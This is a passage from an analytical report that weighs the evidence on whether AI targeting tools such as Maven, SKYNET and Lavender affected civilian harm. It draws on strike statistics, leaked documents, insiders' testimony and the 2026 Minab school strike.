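The risk may still have changed. The 95 per cent range for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. An analyst would need nearly 600 strikes in each period to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 20 per cent. Even in 2026, a record year, US forces had carried out only 104 by the end of November, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

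The study also seems to include incidents with weak or contested evidence. Its minimum is 104 deaths in four years, but the 2025 archive has a minimum of only 91 deaths graded "confirmed" or "fair" since 2007. Another force may therefore have carried out some of the 217 strikes, and a few wrong attributions could noticeably change either share.

### What else changed in 2017

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi reports these changes and says the military also used private contractors more. In March 2019, The Intercept reported that attacks had at least tripled under Trump and linked looser rules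 to mistakes, without citing AI as a cause.

If the new rules alone would have doubled the share of harmful strikes, from 14 to 28 per cent, then the observed 20 per cent would mean that something, perhaps Maven, had prevented a good deal of harm. If the new rules made no difference, Maven might have caused the whole increase. The before-and-after figures are consistent with both possibilities. They are also hard to interpret because the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules. Comparing only the strikes between the rule change and Maven's arrival with those that followed would avoid this problem, but would leave fewer strikes to compare.

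Record-keeping may have changed as well. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and Airwars later took over the work. The Bureau had estimated 10 to 58 civilian deaths since 2007. Airwars raised the estimate to between 71 and 139, partly because it had obtained new official records. If people looked harder for victims in 2018 and 2019 than in 2016, recorded harm would have risen even if actual harm had not.

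It's also unclear how many of the 153 later strikes involved Maven. Operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare's review of Manson's book, and its detections were wrong more than half the time. Manson reports that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. If many of the later strikes didn't involve AI, comparing the two periods would understate any effect Maven had, good or bad.

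Shabibi concedes most of this, writing that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The study is right in its more careful claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia. Its headline is also literally true, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the deaths.

### The case that AI spares civilians

Palantir responded to the study with a statement that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report for the American research organisation CNA, makes the argument more carefully. It starts from thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen and works out how each kind of mistake came about. In one example, a pilot wrongly connected a report of a threat with a place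 where there were civilians and friendly troops, and attacked it. Software that compared the two locations could have warned the pilot.

Mistakes like this were common long before Maven. In July 2016 US forces bombed what they took for Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar in Syria and reported 85 fighters killed. Azmat Khan, who investigated such strikes for the New York Times, found that the bombs had hit houses and killed more than 120 villagers. An AI system could make many errors and still lead to fewer civilian deaths than this.

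Supporters also point out that software notices things people miss. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot, and that Maven began to pick up people whom the human screeners had not seen. *Point, click, destroy*, The Economist's review of Manson's book, describes a case where the AI spotted a shepherd in under a second and the analyst took 40 seconds, a difference that gives a crew more time to hold its fire.

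These are good reasons to think AI could protect civilians, but they describe capabilities rather than results. Maven's founders wanted above all to save soldiers' lives, and Inside Story's reviewer saw little sign in the book that they paid much attention to civilian casualties.

The two sides may also be measuring different things. Supporters usually mean that AI reduces the harm per strike, while critics worry about total deaths. Maven's goals include finding more targets faster, which could lead to more strikes. If AI cut the harm per strike by a third but doubled the number of strikes, total harm would rise by a third, and both sides could cite the figures as support.

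### The van near Barisha

In one case, both a Maven detection and the outcome of the attack that followed are public. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on his compound. According to Manson's book, as Shabibi recounts it, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on a van carrying three men. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The other two men died, and he lost his right hand.

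The Pentagon said the men were combatants who had ignored warning shots. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) checks this against the military's own assessment, a secret June 2020 report that NPR obtained, with redactions, through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The warning shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the moving van, so even at 15 miles an hour the driver had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

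The rest of the evidence was thin. A pilot took a second explosion as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the assessors could not determine what had exploded. An official told reporters that someone in the van had fired at the helicopters, but a later internal email said that nobody had. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex on any intelligence that made the men "unlawful enemy belligerents". Central Command found no record that anyone wrote it. The assessors doubted the survivor's account but apparently never contacted him.

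The detection was correct because there was a van on the road, so an evaluator who scored Maven only on whether it found vehicles would count Barisha as a success. The doubtful step was people's later decision that the van was hostile. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the CNA report on how AI could protect civilians, told NPR that he would call the attack a misidentification.

The men might have died even without Maven. The troops might never have noticed the van, or they might have noticed it later, when it was closer and more alarming. NPR's account of the file doesn't mention Maven, and the public learned of Maven's role only from Manson's book in 2026. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting but has never released the results.

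### What lawsuits and records requests have revealed

Other released files show that the military knew of more allegations than it admitted. A document that The Intercept (2019) obtained under the Freedom of Information Act shows that Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two of them credible. The command had not told the public this. Internal records for the first half of 2019, which The Intercept (2020) obtained, list seven attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command publicly admitted no civilian casualties in Somalia for the whole of 2019.

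Released files also help outsiders judge how carefully the military investigated civilian harm. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's inquiry into a strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 that killed a woman and a child. The inquiry acknowledged both deaths but found that the strike had followed standard procedures. In Iraq and Syria, the US-led coalition repeatedly asked Airwars for coordinates and other details of alleged incidents. Airwars later learned from released documents that officials had often ignored its answers (*In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths*, Responsible Statecraft, 2022).

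Official casualty figures would be a poor basis for judging whether AI reduced civilian harm, even if the military published them in full. The 2018 records and remarks by a former commander suggest that Africa Command may have counted every man of military age it killed as a combatant. Under that practice, a system that led crews to kill more male farmers and fewer children would appear to have reduced civilian deaths.

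Lawsuits have revealed much less about the software. David writes in a Literary Review piece on Manson's book that Maven's records are not subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act. A requester may obtain the file on a strike without learning whether AI played any part in it. Outsiders learned most of what they know about Israel's targeting databases from leaks.

The military itself may not always know whether AI was used in a strike. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for a series of strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the first time the US military had publicly connected the technology to individual strikes. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But when reporters asked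 about AI's part in the strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If that answer was accurate, nobody had recorded whether AI was used, which is the most basic fact needed to compare strikes made with and without it.

### Four numbers, and why they are not enough

The simplest useful release would be four numbers: how many strikes used AI, how many did not, and how many in each group harmed civilians. These numbers would reveal no location, source or weakness. To produce them, the military would have to record what the software did for each strike, not just whether staff used it.

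The four numbers could still mislead. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that military AI mostly helps with unidentified or moving targets, which are probably more dangerous to attack than fixed ones that analysts have studied for months. The invented figures below show the possible effect.

| Strikes that harmed civilians | Moving targets | Fixed targets | All targets |
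|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |
| Without AI | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 80 (6%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

AI does better against both kinds of target but looks worse overall because commanders used it mainly against the harder kind. A fair comparison has to match strikes by type of target, place, time of day, weapon and the rules in force. People assessing the harm should not know which strikes used AI.

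The share of strikes that kill civilians also depends on what counts as a strike. The coalition against Islamic State counted one bomb on one vehicle as a single strike, and did the same for dozens of bombs on a compound. In Yemen in 2025, Airwars found civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents out of more than 1,000 US strikes, or about 3 per cent, compared with over 20 per cent in Somalia after 2017. This difference may be due more to how strikes were counted than to how careful the crews were.

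The supporters' best evidence would not appear in strike records. If Maven shows a child near the target and the commander calls off the attack, there is no strike to count. An examiner would need a log of cancelled attacks with the reasons for each, and a record of targets the software proposed that staff would not otherwise have considered.

Gary Marcus argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will really know whether AI helps or hurts until the military studies collateral damage empirically. The United States has been moving away from such study. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, and that the Trump administration has tried to close the Pentagon's civilian protection centre.

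Strikes without AI are also becoming scarce. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, which leaves hardly any to compare them with. The records from Iraq, Syria and Somalia between 2017 and 2019 probably contain a better comparison group, because the software was new then and many crews worked without it. The military has long since replaced the models used in those years, so releasing the records would reveal little to an enemy, but they would also be weak evidence of how the current software performs.

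## Leaked documents and insiders' testimony

Casualty records can't show how many people a targeting system flags by mistake, because many wrong flags never lead to a strike. The few public error rates came mostly from people who spoke or copied files without permission. Slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA) give the false-alarm rate of a program that searched for al-Qaeda couriers. Israeli intelligence officers have described how often a system called Lavender was wrong about who belonged to Hamas. A leaked US Army memo addresses the more basic question of whether the army could see what people were doing on a new command network.

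### Judging a source nobody can name

A leaked document records exact figures and a date, so outsiders can check its arithmetic years later. But it rarely shows what anyone did with the results, and its author may have been trying to impress a superior. An insider can describe what happened next, but may misremember or may have seen only part of the process. Reporters therefore look for several insiders who held different jobs and could have contradicted each other.

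A source's motives can indicate which way their account is likely to be wrong. An official who admits a fault in their own project is more credible than one who denies it. Whistleblowers' motives can be mixed. An officer who regrets approving strikes may want to expose a bad system, but may also find it easier to blame a machine than to blame colleagues.

Officials often reveal more than they intend when they respond to a leak. For example, a spokesperson who calls a document out of date has accepted that it is genuine, though a refusal to comment confirms nothing.

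Leaks and insiders' testimony overrepresent faults even if every witness is honest, because few people will risk prosecution to report that a system works well. A leak can establish that a fault existed, but outsiders cannot reliably infer from it how common such faults are.

### SKYNET: seven phones among 55 million

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the SKYNET slides. One set, dated 5 June 2012 and published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describes a search for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts assumed that couriers travel and use their phones in unusual ways, so they scored about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan on 80 behavioural features. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015) reports that the program looked for signs such as overnight trips, frequent changes of SIM card and phones that only received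 calls.

The analysts had seven known courier phones. They held out each phone in turn, trained the program to tell the other six from a random sample of Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it scored the one held out. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier, which is reasonable when couriers are so rare.

The analysts' first method compared each phone with the average of the known couriers. To catch half of the couriers, it had to flag at least 20 per cent of everyone else. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, cut the false-alarm rate to 0.18 per cent while still missing half of the couriers. The analysts then collected more phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", kept those with "interesting" travel patterns and added them to the training data. This cut the rate to 0.008 per cent.

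These are tiny percentages of a very large number. At 0.18 per cent, the program would wrongly flag about 99,000 of the 55 million phones, and at 0.008 per cent about 4,400. What share of the flags would be right depends on how many couriers there were, which the NSA did not state. If *N* is the number of courier phones and *f* the false-alarm rate:

precision = 0.5*N* ÷ (0.5*N* + 55,000,000 × *f*)

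| Courier phones in the 55 million | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

Even at the better rate, Pakistan would have needed 8,800 courier phones for half of the flags to be right.

Both rates are uncertain. The analysts measured false alarms on 100,000 phones, so 0.008 per cent means the program flagged eight. With so few, the true number of false alarms among 55 million could plausibly be anywhere from 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is much less certain, because it comes from only seven couriers' phones, of which the program missed about half. If it found four, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent. The extra training data also slightly worsened another of the analysts' measures, which reflects how high the hidden couriers ranked.

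Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism of the NSA's model in 2016. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his objection that the NSA had very few known terrorists on whom to train and test the model. He added that the results were worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it used for training. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reports his view that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

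The analysts left each courier's phone out of the training data before scoring it, so the charge of testing on the training data doesn't apply to the couriers. It may apply to the 100,000 random phones in the test, because the slides don't make clear whether those phones were also in the training data. If they were, the program had already learned to classify them as innocent, and the real false-alarm rate would be higher than the reported one. Ball's point about the small number of known couriers is harder to answer. The seven phones may have belonged to fewer than seven people, and a program trained on one of a courier's two phones should detect the other more easily.

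The NSA's second check gave a better result. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, the agency already had 21 under surveillance, when a random draw of 500 would have contained 0.64 on average. The scores clearly did better than chance at finding phones the NSA was already watching, but the check couldn't show whether the agency's suspicions were correct. The NSA may also have been watching those 21 phones for many different reasons. The Intercept noted that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone labelled only "Sikh Extremist".

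### The journalist at the top of the list

The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The analysts labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

The slide gives a number for Zaidan in a US terrorism database, so the government had apparently listed him before SKYNET scored his phone. Critics often cite him as someone the program mistook for a terrorist, which isn't quite right. SKYNET was meant to find phones that behaved like a courier's, and Zaidan's did. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received recordings from him, which required journeys and contacts much like a courier's.

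Letters from bin Laden's compound provide independent evidence that al-Qaeda dealt with Zaidan as a journalist. In 2010 bin Laden wanted a documentary by Zaidan to come out on the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks, told his deputies to stay out of the details, and worried that American spies might follow reporters to him. The letters were private, and bin Laden had no reason to protect Zaidan's reputation in them.

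Nobody outside the government knows whether a SKYNET score ever led to a strike. In 2014 the former NSA director Michael Hayden said that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, but he was not talking about SKYNET. A second set of slides, which the ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) summarises, lists "analytic triage" after the automated search, which suggests that people sorted the results. The ACLU's catalogue dates those slides to 2007, while The Intercept dates them to 2012. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that officials chose targets from such scores alone, and more likely that the scores were one source among several.

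The base-rate calculation therefore doesn't support the claim that SKYNET killed thousands of innocent people. The analysts chose where to cut off the list, and the slides show them examining the top 500 phones, not 99,000. The calculation does show that the scores weren't safe to use without a lot of further checking. The NSA declined to answer detailed questions. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who feared that the United States was trying to kill him, after the government invoked state secrets.

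### Lavender's 90 per cent

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) described an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and therefore as possible bombing targets. The report appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The two outlets had already reported on the Gospel, a system that proposes buildings to attack. According to Common Dreams, Abraham spoke to six intelligence officers who were directly involved in using AI to generate targets during the war.

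The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. According to Abraham, the army approved sweeping use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people on it and judged that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly.

As the officers described it, this was a better test than anything in the SKYNET slides, because a random sample of the list measures precision directly, without a guess at the base rate. If the sample's 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong to the groups. A sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the number would be between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

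Lavender and SKYNET may have had almost identical false-alarm rates. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, and wrongly flagging 3,700 of those who were not militants gives a rate of 0.16 per cent, close to SKYNET's first rate of 0.18 per cent. Lavender's precision was far higher because Israel was looking for tens of thousands of people in a small territory, while the NSA was looking for a handful of couriers in a country of more than 180 million.

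The 90 per cent figure applies only to the list that the staff sampled. Ednews' *Interesting revelation*, a repost of a Guardian article, reports that Lavender identified 37,000 people "at one stage", and Abraham's sources said the total rose and fell as the army changed the score needed to count as an operative. Lowering that score adds people whom the system rates as less likely to be operatives. As a hypothetical example, the staff might have sampled a list of 20,000 people and found it 90 per cent correct. If the army then added 17,000 people, of whom only 70 per cent were operatives, the longer list would be 81 per cent correct and contain 7,100 mistakes.

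When the staff looked for mistakes, they checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, not how important he was, whether he was at home or who else lived there. If a bomb killed a junior member together with his family, Lavender's result would still count as correct. The label was also loosely defined. One source told Abraham that the training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. A checker who shared the army's broader definition would have marked them as correctly identified.

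One source said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that it was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would detect that an operative's phone had passed to his wife, but not that a man had only a loose connection to Hamas. Abraham reports that the army knew Lavender sometimes flagged people with such loose connections.

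### What the Israeli military disputed

Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed. The military described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack, and denied using AI to predict whether a person was a terrorist.

Part of this is consistent with the officers' account. A database that combines many sources can also rank the people in it, and calling it a database doesn't explain how officers used it. The denial that AI predicted who was a terrorist directly contradicts their account, and outsiders can't resolve the contradiction without access to the software or its records.

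Six witnesses is a fairly good number for a secret programme, but newspaper coverage around the world did not add to it. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes that even the Guardian's detailed report relied on the same sources as +972. That report still has some value as a check, because the Guardian's editors could judge whether those people were credible.

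One supporting document predates the war. *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S.", argued for a machine that could rapidly generate thousands of targets. Abraham confirmed that the author was the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book makes it more believable that the army built such a system, but it can't confirm the 90 per cent or 20-second figures, for which the public has only the officers' word.

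Some of the officers' claims are also more reliable than others. Someone who approved targets would know first-hand how long each approval took. The accuracy figure came from a check that some of the six may only have heard about, and nobody has published the sample, the checkers' instructions or the results. The officers' descriptions of the army as a whole, such as the claim that it "almost completely relied" on Lavender in the first weeks, cover more than any one officer could have observed.

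### A secret list of the dead

In August 2025 the same outlets and the Guardian published figures from an Israeli military intelligence database. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that in May 2025 the database named 47,653 people whom the army considered active fighters in Gaza. The database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900. Israeli officials had been giving much higher and less consistent figures for the number of fighters killed.

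| Date | Who gave the figure | Fighters killed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Senior security official | More than 10,000 |
| December 2023 | Official military assessment | 7,860 |
| February 2024 | Military spokesperson, then the army a week later | 13,000, then 12,000 |
| August 2024 | Army | 17,000 |
| October 2024 | Army | 14,000 |
| November 2024 | Prime Minister Netanyahu | Close to 20,000 |
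| May 2025 | Leaked database | 8,900 |

Intelligence sources attributed some of the high numbers to an older tally that listed no names and relied largely on field commanders' reports. One source who had accompanied troops said people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". In the database, by contrast, a specific piece of intelligence supported each death that the army considered certain.

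Outsiders can check some of the leaked figures against each other. The database listed 34,973 members of Hamas and 12,702 of Islamic Jihad, which add up to 47,675, or 22 more than the stated total. +972 Magazine explains that a small number of people belonged to both groups, which would account for the difference. Such a check can expose a copying error or a careless forgery, but a careful forgery would pass it.

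Better support comes from Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials, who estimated in December 2024 that the two groups had lost about 6,500 members, including politicians, according to the Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada. The private figures from Hamas and Israeli intelligence were much closer to each other than to Netanyahu's, which is significant because Hamas has a reason to play down its losses and Israeli intelligence has a reason to exaggerate them.

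The headline figure of 83 per cent for the civilian share of deaths is less certain than the count of dead fighters. The reporters subtracted the 8,900 fighters from the Gaza health ministry's total of 53,000 dead and treated everyone else as a civilian. But their own sources said that the database left out fighters whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. If 5,000 such people had died, the civilian share would be 74 per cent, so the words "at least" in the headline are unjustified. The ministry's total may also be too low. If it missed 20,000 deaths, all of them civilians, the share would be 88 per cent. For Netanyahu's claim of one civilian killed per fighter to be true, the database would have to be missing about 17,600 dead fighters, twice as many as it contained.

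The military confirmed that the database existed. In its first reply, to +972 and Local Call, it did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, it said it wished to rephrase and called the figures incorrect, but did not provide correct ones. A spokesperson did not immediately explain the change. The first reply is probably more informative, since the military had no reason to leave a damaging figure undisputed if it knew the figure was wrong.

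The database could also be used to test Lavender. Sources said the names in the database came from the groups' internal documents, which the army had obtained, though the reporters could not verify this. Any of those documents that Lavender did not use as input would give a largely independent record of who belonged to the groups. Someone with both lists could count how many of the 37,000 people appear in the documents. But the reporters obtained only totals, not names, and nobody has published such a comparison.

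### The army memo on NGC2

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new battlefield network, meant to give commanders a shared picture of operations. In July 2025 the army hired Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others for about $100 million. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, a technology official who helps decide whether army software is safe to use, wrote a memo that called for treating the prototype as "very high risk". Pomerleau first reported the memo in the Breaking Defense article *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

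Reuters also saw the memo. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and that the system did not log what they did. "We cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. Outside companies' applications were running on the system without an army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed review.

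The memo is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview. It has a date and a named author, Chiulli, whose job was to find such problems and who wrote it for colleagues who could check it. The replies also did not refute most of its claims.

| Who replied | What they said | Does it contradict the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril | The memo was an "outdated snapshot" and the problems were already fixed | No: it concerns a later date |
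| Palantir | "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform" | No: the memo covered the whole network, including other firms' applications |
| Leonel Garciga, the army's chief information officer | Many problems took days or weeks to fix, and perhaps one application still had some | No: it confirms that there were problems |
| Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder | The missing features already existed and had not been part of the first prototype | No: it explains why they were missing |

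Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports that Luckey also said people had planted the story in bad faith. They may have, since someone who wanted to hurt Anduril would choose an alarming memo and wait until it was a few weeks old. But the motive affects only what the public sees and when, not what Chiulli found on 5 September.

The memo contains little about how well the prototype worked. That same month, soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado used it to fire 26 live artillery missions, and Anduril wrote that they fired in seconds while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. Anduril's account is compatible with the memo, because a fast network can still be insecure. The reported findings also did not address whether the tracks on the screen were correct. But without a log of users' actions, it would be very hard for anyone, including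 the army, to work out later who had looked at a track or changed it.

It is harder to establish whether the army has fixed the problems than that they existed. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (August 2026) reported from a test in the Mojave Desert that security teams were now scanning each application before and during use. An officer said monitoring tools had detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it. This suggests that the army can now see much more of what its software does, but not necessarily what users do. The army had invited the reporters, and its own officials gave the account of the repairs.

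GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit published that month, doesn't settle the question either. It deals mainly with the schedule and cost of NGC2. It describes the common operational picture as still in development and lists a review of the system's vulnerabilities among the topics for future tests. In October Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the network's data layer, starting with the army's I Corps, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anduril wins up to $1.8B Army deal*.

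The army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, responded to the affair in October 2025 by saying that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that officials should raise such concerns in conversation. That might well get a fault fixed sooner, but it would also leave auditors and potential leakers with fewer written records.

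## Minab, 2026: what outsiders and insiders each established about one strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Within two weeks outsiders had good evidence that the missiles were American and that the building had been a school for years, but they couldn't tell why it was on a target list. Almost everything the public knows about the reason comes from anonymous US officials, because the Pentagon had not released its inquiry by early December.

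### Whose missiles

The public evidence pointed to the United States as the source of the strike on the school, although President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had hit it and that the Iranians "have no accuracy whatsoever" (The Intercept, 2026). Iran's Mehr news agency released a video of a missile diving almost vertically into the Revolutionary Guard naval base next to the school. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), Bellingcat located the scene, and John Gilbert, an arms control specialist, said that the footage "conclusively shows a Tomahawk cruise missile".

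But that missile hit the base, not the school. Iran's state broadcaster also posted four photographs of missile fragments on a table in front of the ruined school, where anyone could have put them. In the CNN analysis *Photos appear to show US Tomahawk missile fragments*, Goodwin, Mezzofiore and Bordeaux (2026) judged that the fragments were from a Tomahawk but could not tell whether they came from the school, the base or somewhere else.

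The case that a Tomahawk hit the school therefore depends partly on what hit the site next door. Amnesty International UK added that the school's roof had collapsed flat, which indicates a strike from above. It also said that only US forces were using Tomahawks in this war. Trump suggested that Iran had some too, but Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, notes that Iran is not known to have any. Trump's remark about accuracy also weakens his own theory, since an inaccurate weapon is unlikely to hit the same building twice.

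Iranian state media supplied much of this material and had an obvious interest in the result. Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed out that Iran's internet shutdown made independent checks difficult. But an analyst who matches the buildings in a video to a satellite image doesn't have to trust whoever filmed it. Confirmation came in March, when a US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to The Public's Radio. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said publicly that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

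### A school in the satellite archive

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base, and several news organisations checked old satellite images to find out when the two were separated. Yuan's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, summarises CNN's findings. In 2013 the school and the base were on a single site. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 appears to show many people playing in the yard.

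According to Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, builders had finished the separating walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, and ground markings for assembly and play. A 2026 Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer dates the conversion to more than a decade earlier. These dates are compatible, because a satellite image can show only that a wall had been built by the day the image was taken.

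The Associated Press also found that the school and the base still lay within one outer wall. A hurried reviewer might have taken them for a single site, since a football pitch could also belong to a base. The painted walls and play markings make a school much more likely, and evidence from the ground confirms it. Amnesty International USA says that it and others verified soon after the attack that the building had been a school for years.

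A school is easy to find in an old image once a news report has told you it is there. Military analysts who had to look through more than a thousand sites had no such hint. Even so, officials told Bloomberg that at least one of them, a US intelligence analyst, recorded in 2019 that somebody had modified the site.

### Counting the dead

Shalev gives two death counts that nearly agree. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, reported 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The prosecutor's breakdown (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) adds up to 155, one fewer than his total.

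Other Iranian figures vary more. The table also includes those from Goodwin and colleagues, Iran's Foreign Ministry, Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood*, Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*, and Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays Iran's Press TV.

| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children |
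|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |
| State media, March | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Foreign Ministry | Not given | More than 170 |
| Press TV, November | 168 | 123 |
| Mehr, November | 175 | "Many" |
| President Pezeshkian, November | Not given | 168 |

The number 168 is given both as the total killed and as the number of children killed, so somebody probably confused the two. The figure of 175 may also count deaths outside the school. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Iranian authorities told the New York Times that the attack had killed at least 175 people, "including scores of civilians", so the dead could include soldiers at the base. The Public's Radio also reports that satellite images showed damage to other buildings in the complex, one of them a clinic.

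The two detailed counts are more credible than the round-number claims because they break the dead down by category, which others can check against names. The difference hardly matters for judging the target list, since the building was full of children by every count.

### What the UN mission found

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its report on 17 September. The UN Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. The report also accuses the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to dismiss the mission as sympathetic to Tehran. According to YAC News, the mission interviewed 73 people for the report as a whole and used satellite images, videos, photographs, weapons analysis and official Iranian statements. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to the US government three times and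 got no reply.

The mission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe". SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran* explains that this means a credible basis for an allegation, enough to justify further investigation. A criminal conviction would require much more.

The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. According to The Journal's *UN mission says 'grounds to believe' US committed war crime*, the mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact" and that the damage was not a side effect of the attack on the base.

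The conclusion that the missiles were aimed at the school is well supported. If one Tomahawk in 100 goes astray, two would independently go astray in only one pair in 10,000, and both would still have to hit the same building. A shared fault, such as one wrong set of coordinates, could easily explain both hits, but then the crews were still aiming at the school. Outsiders could work this out without secret records.

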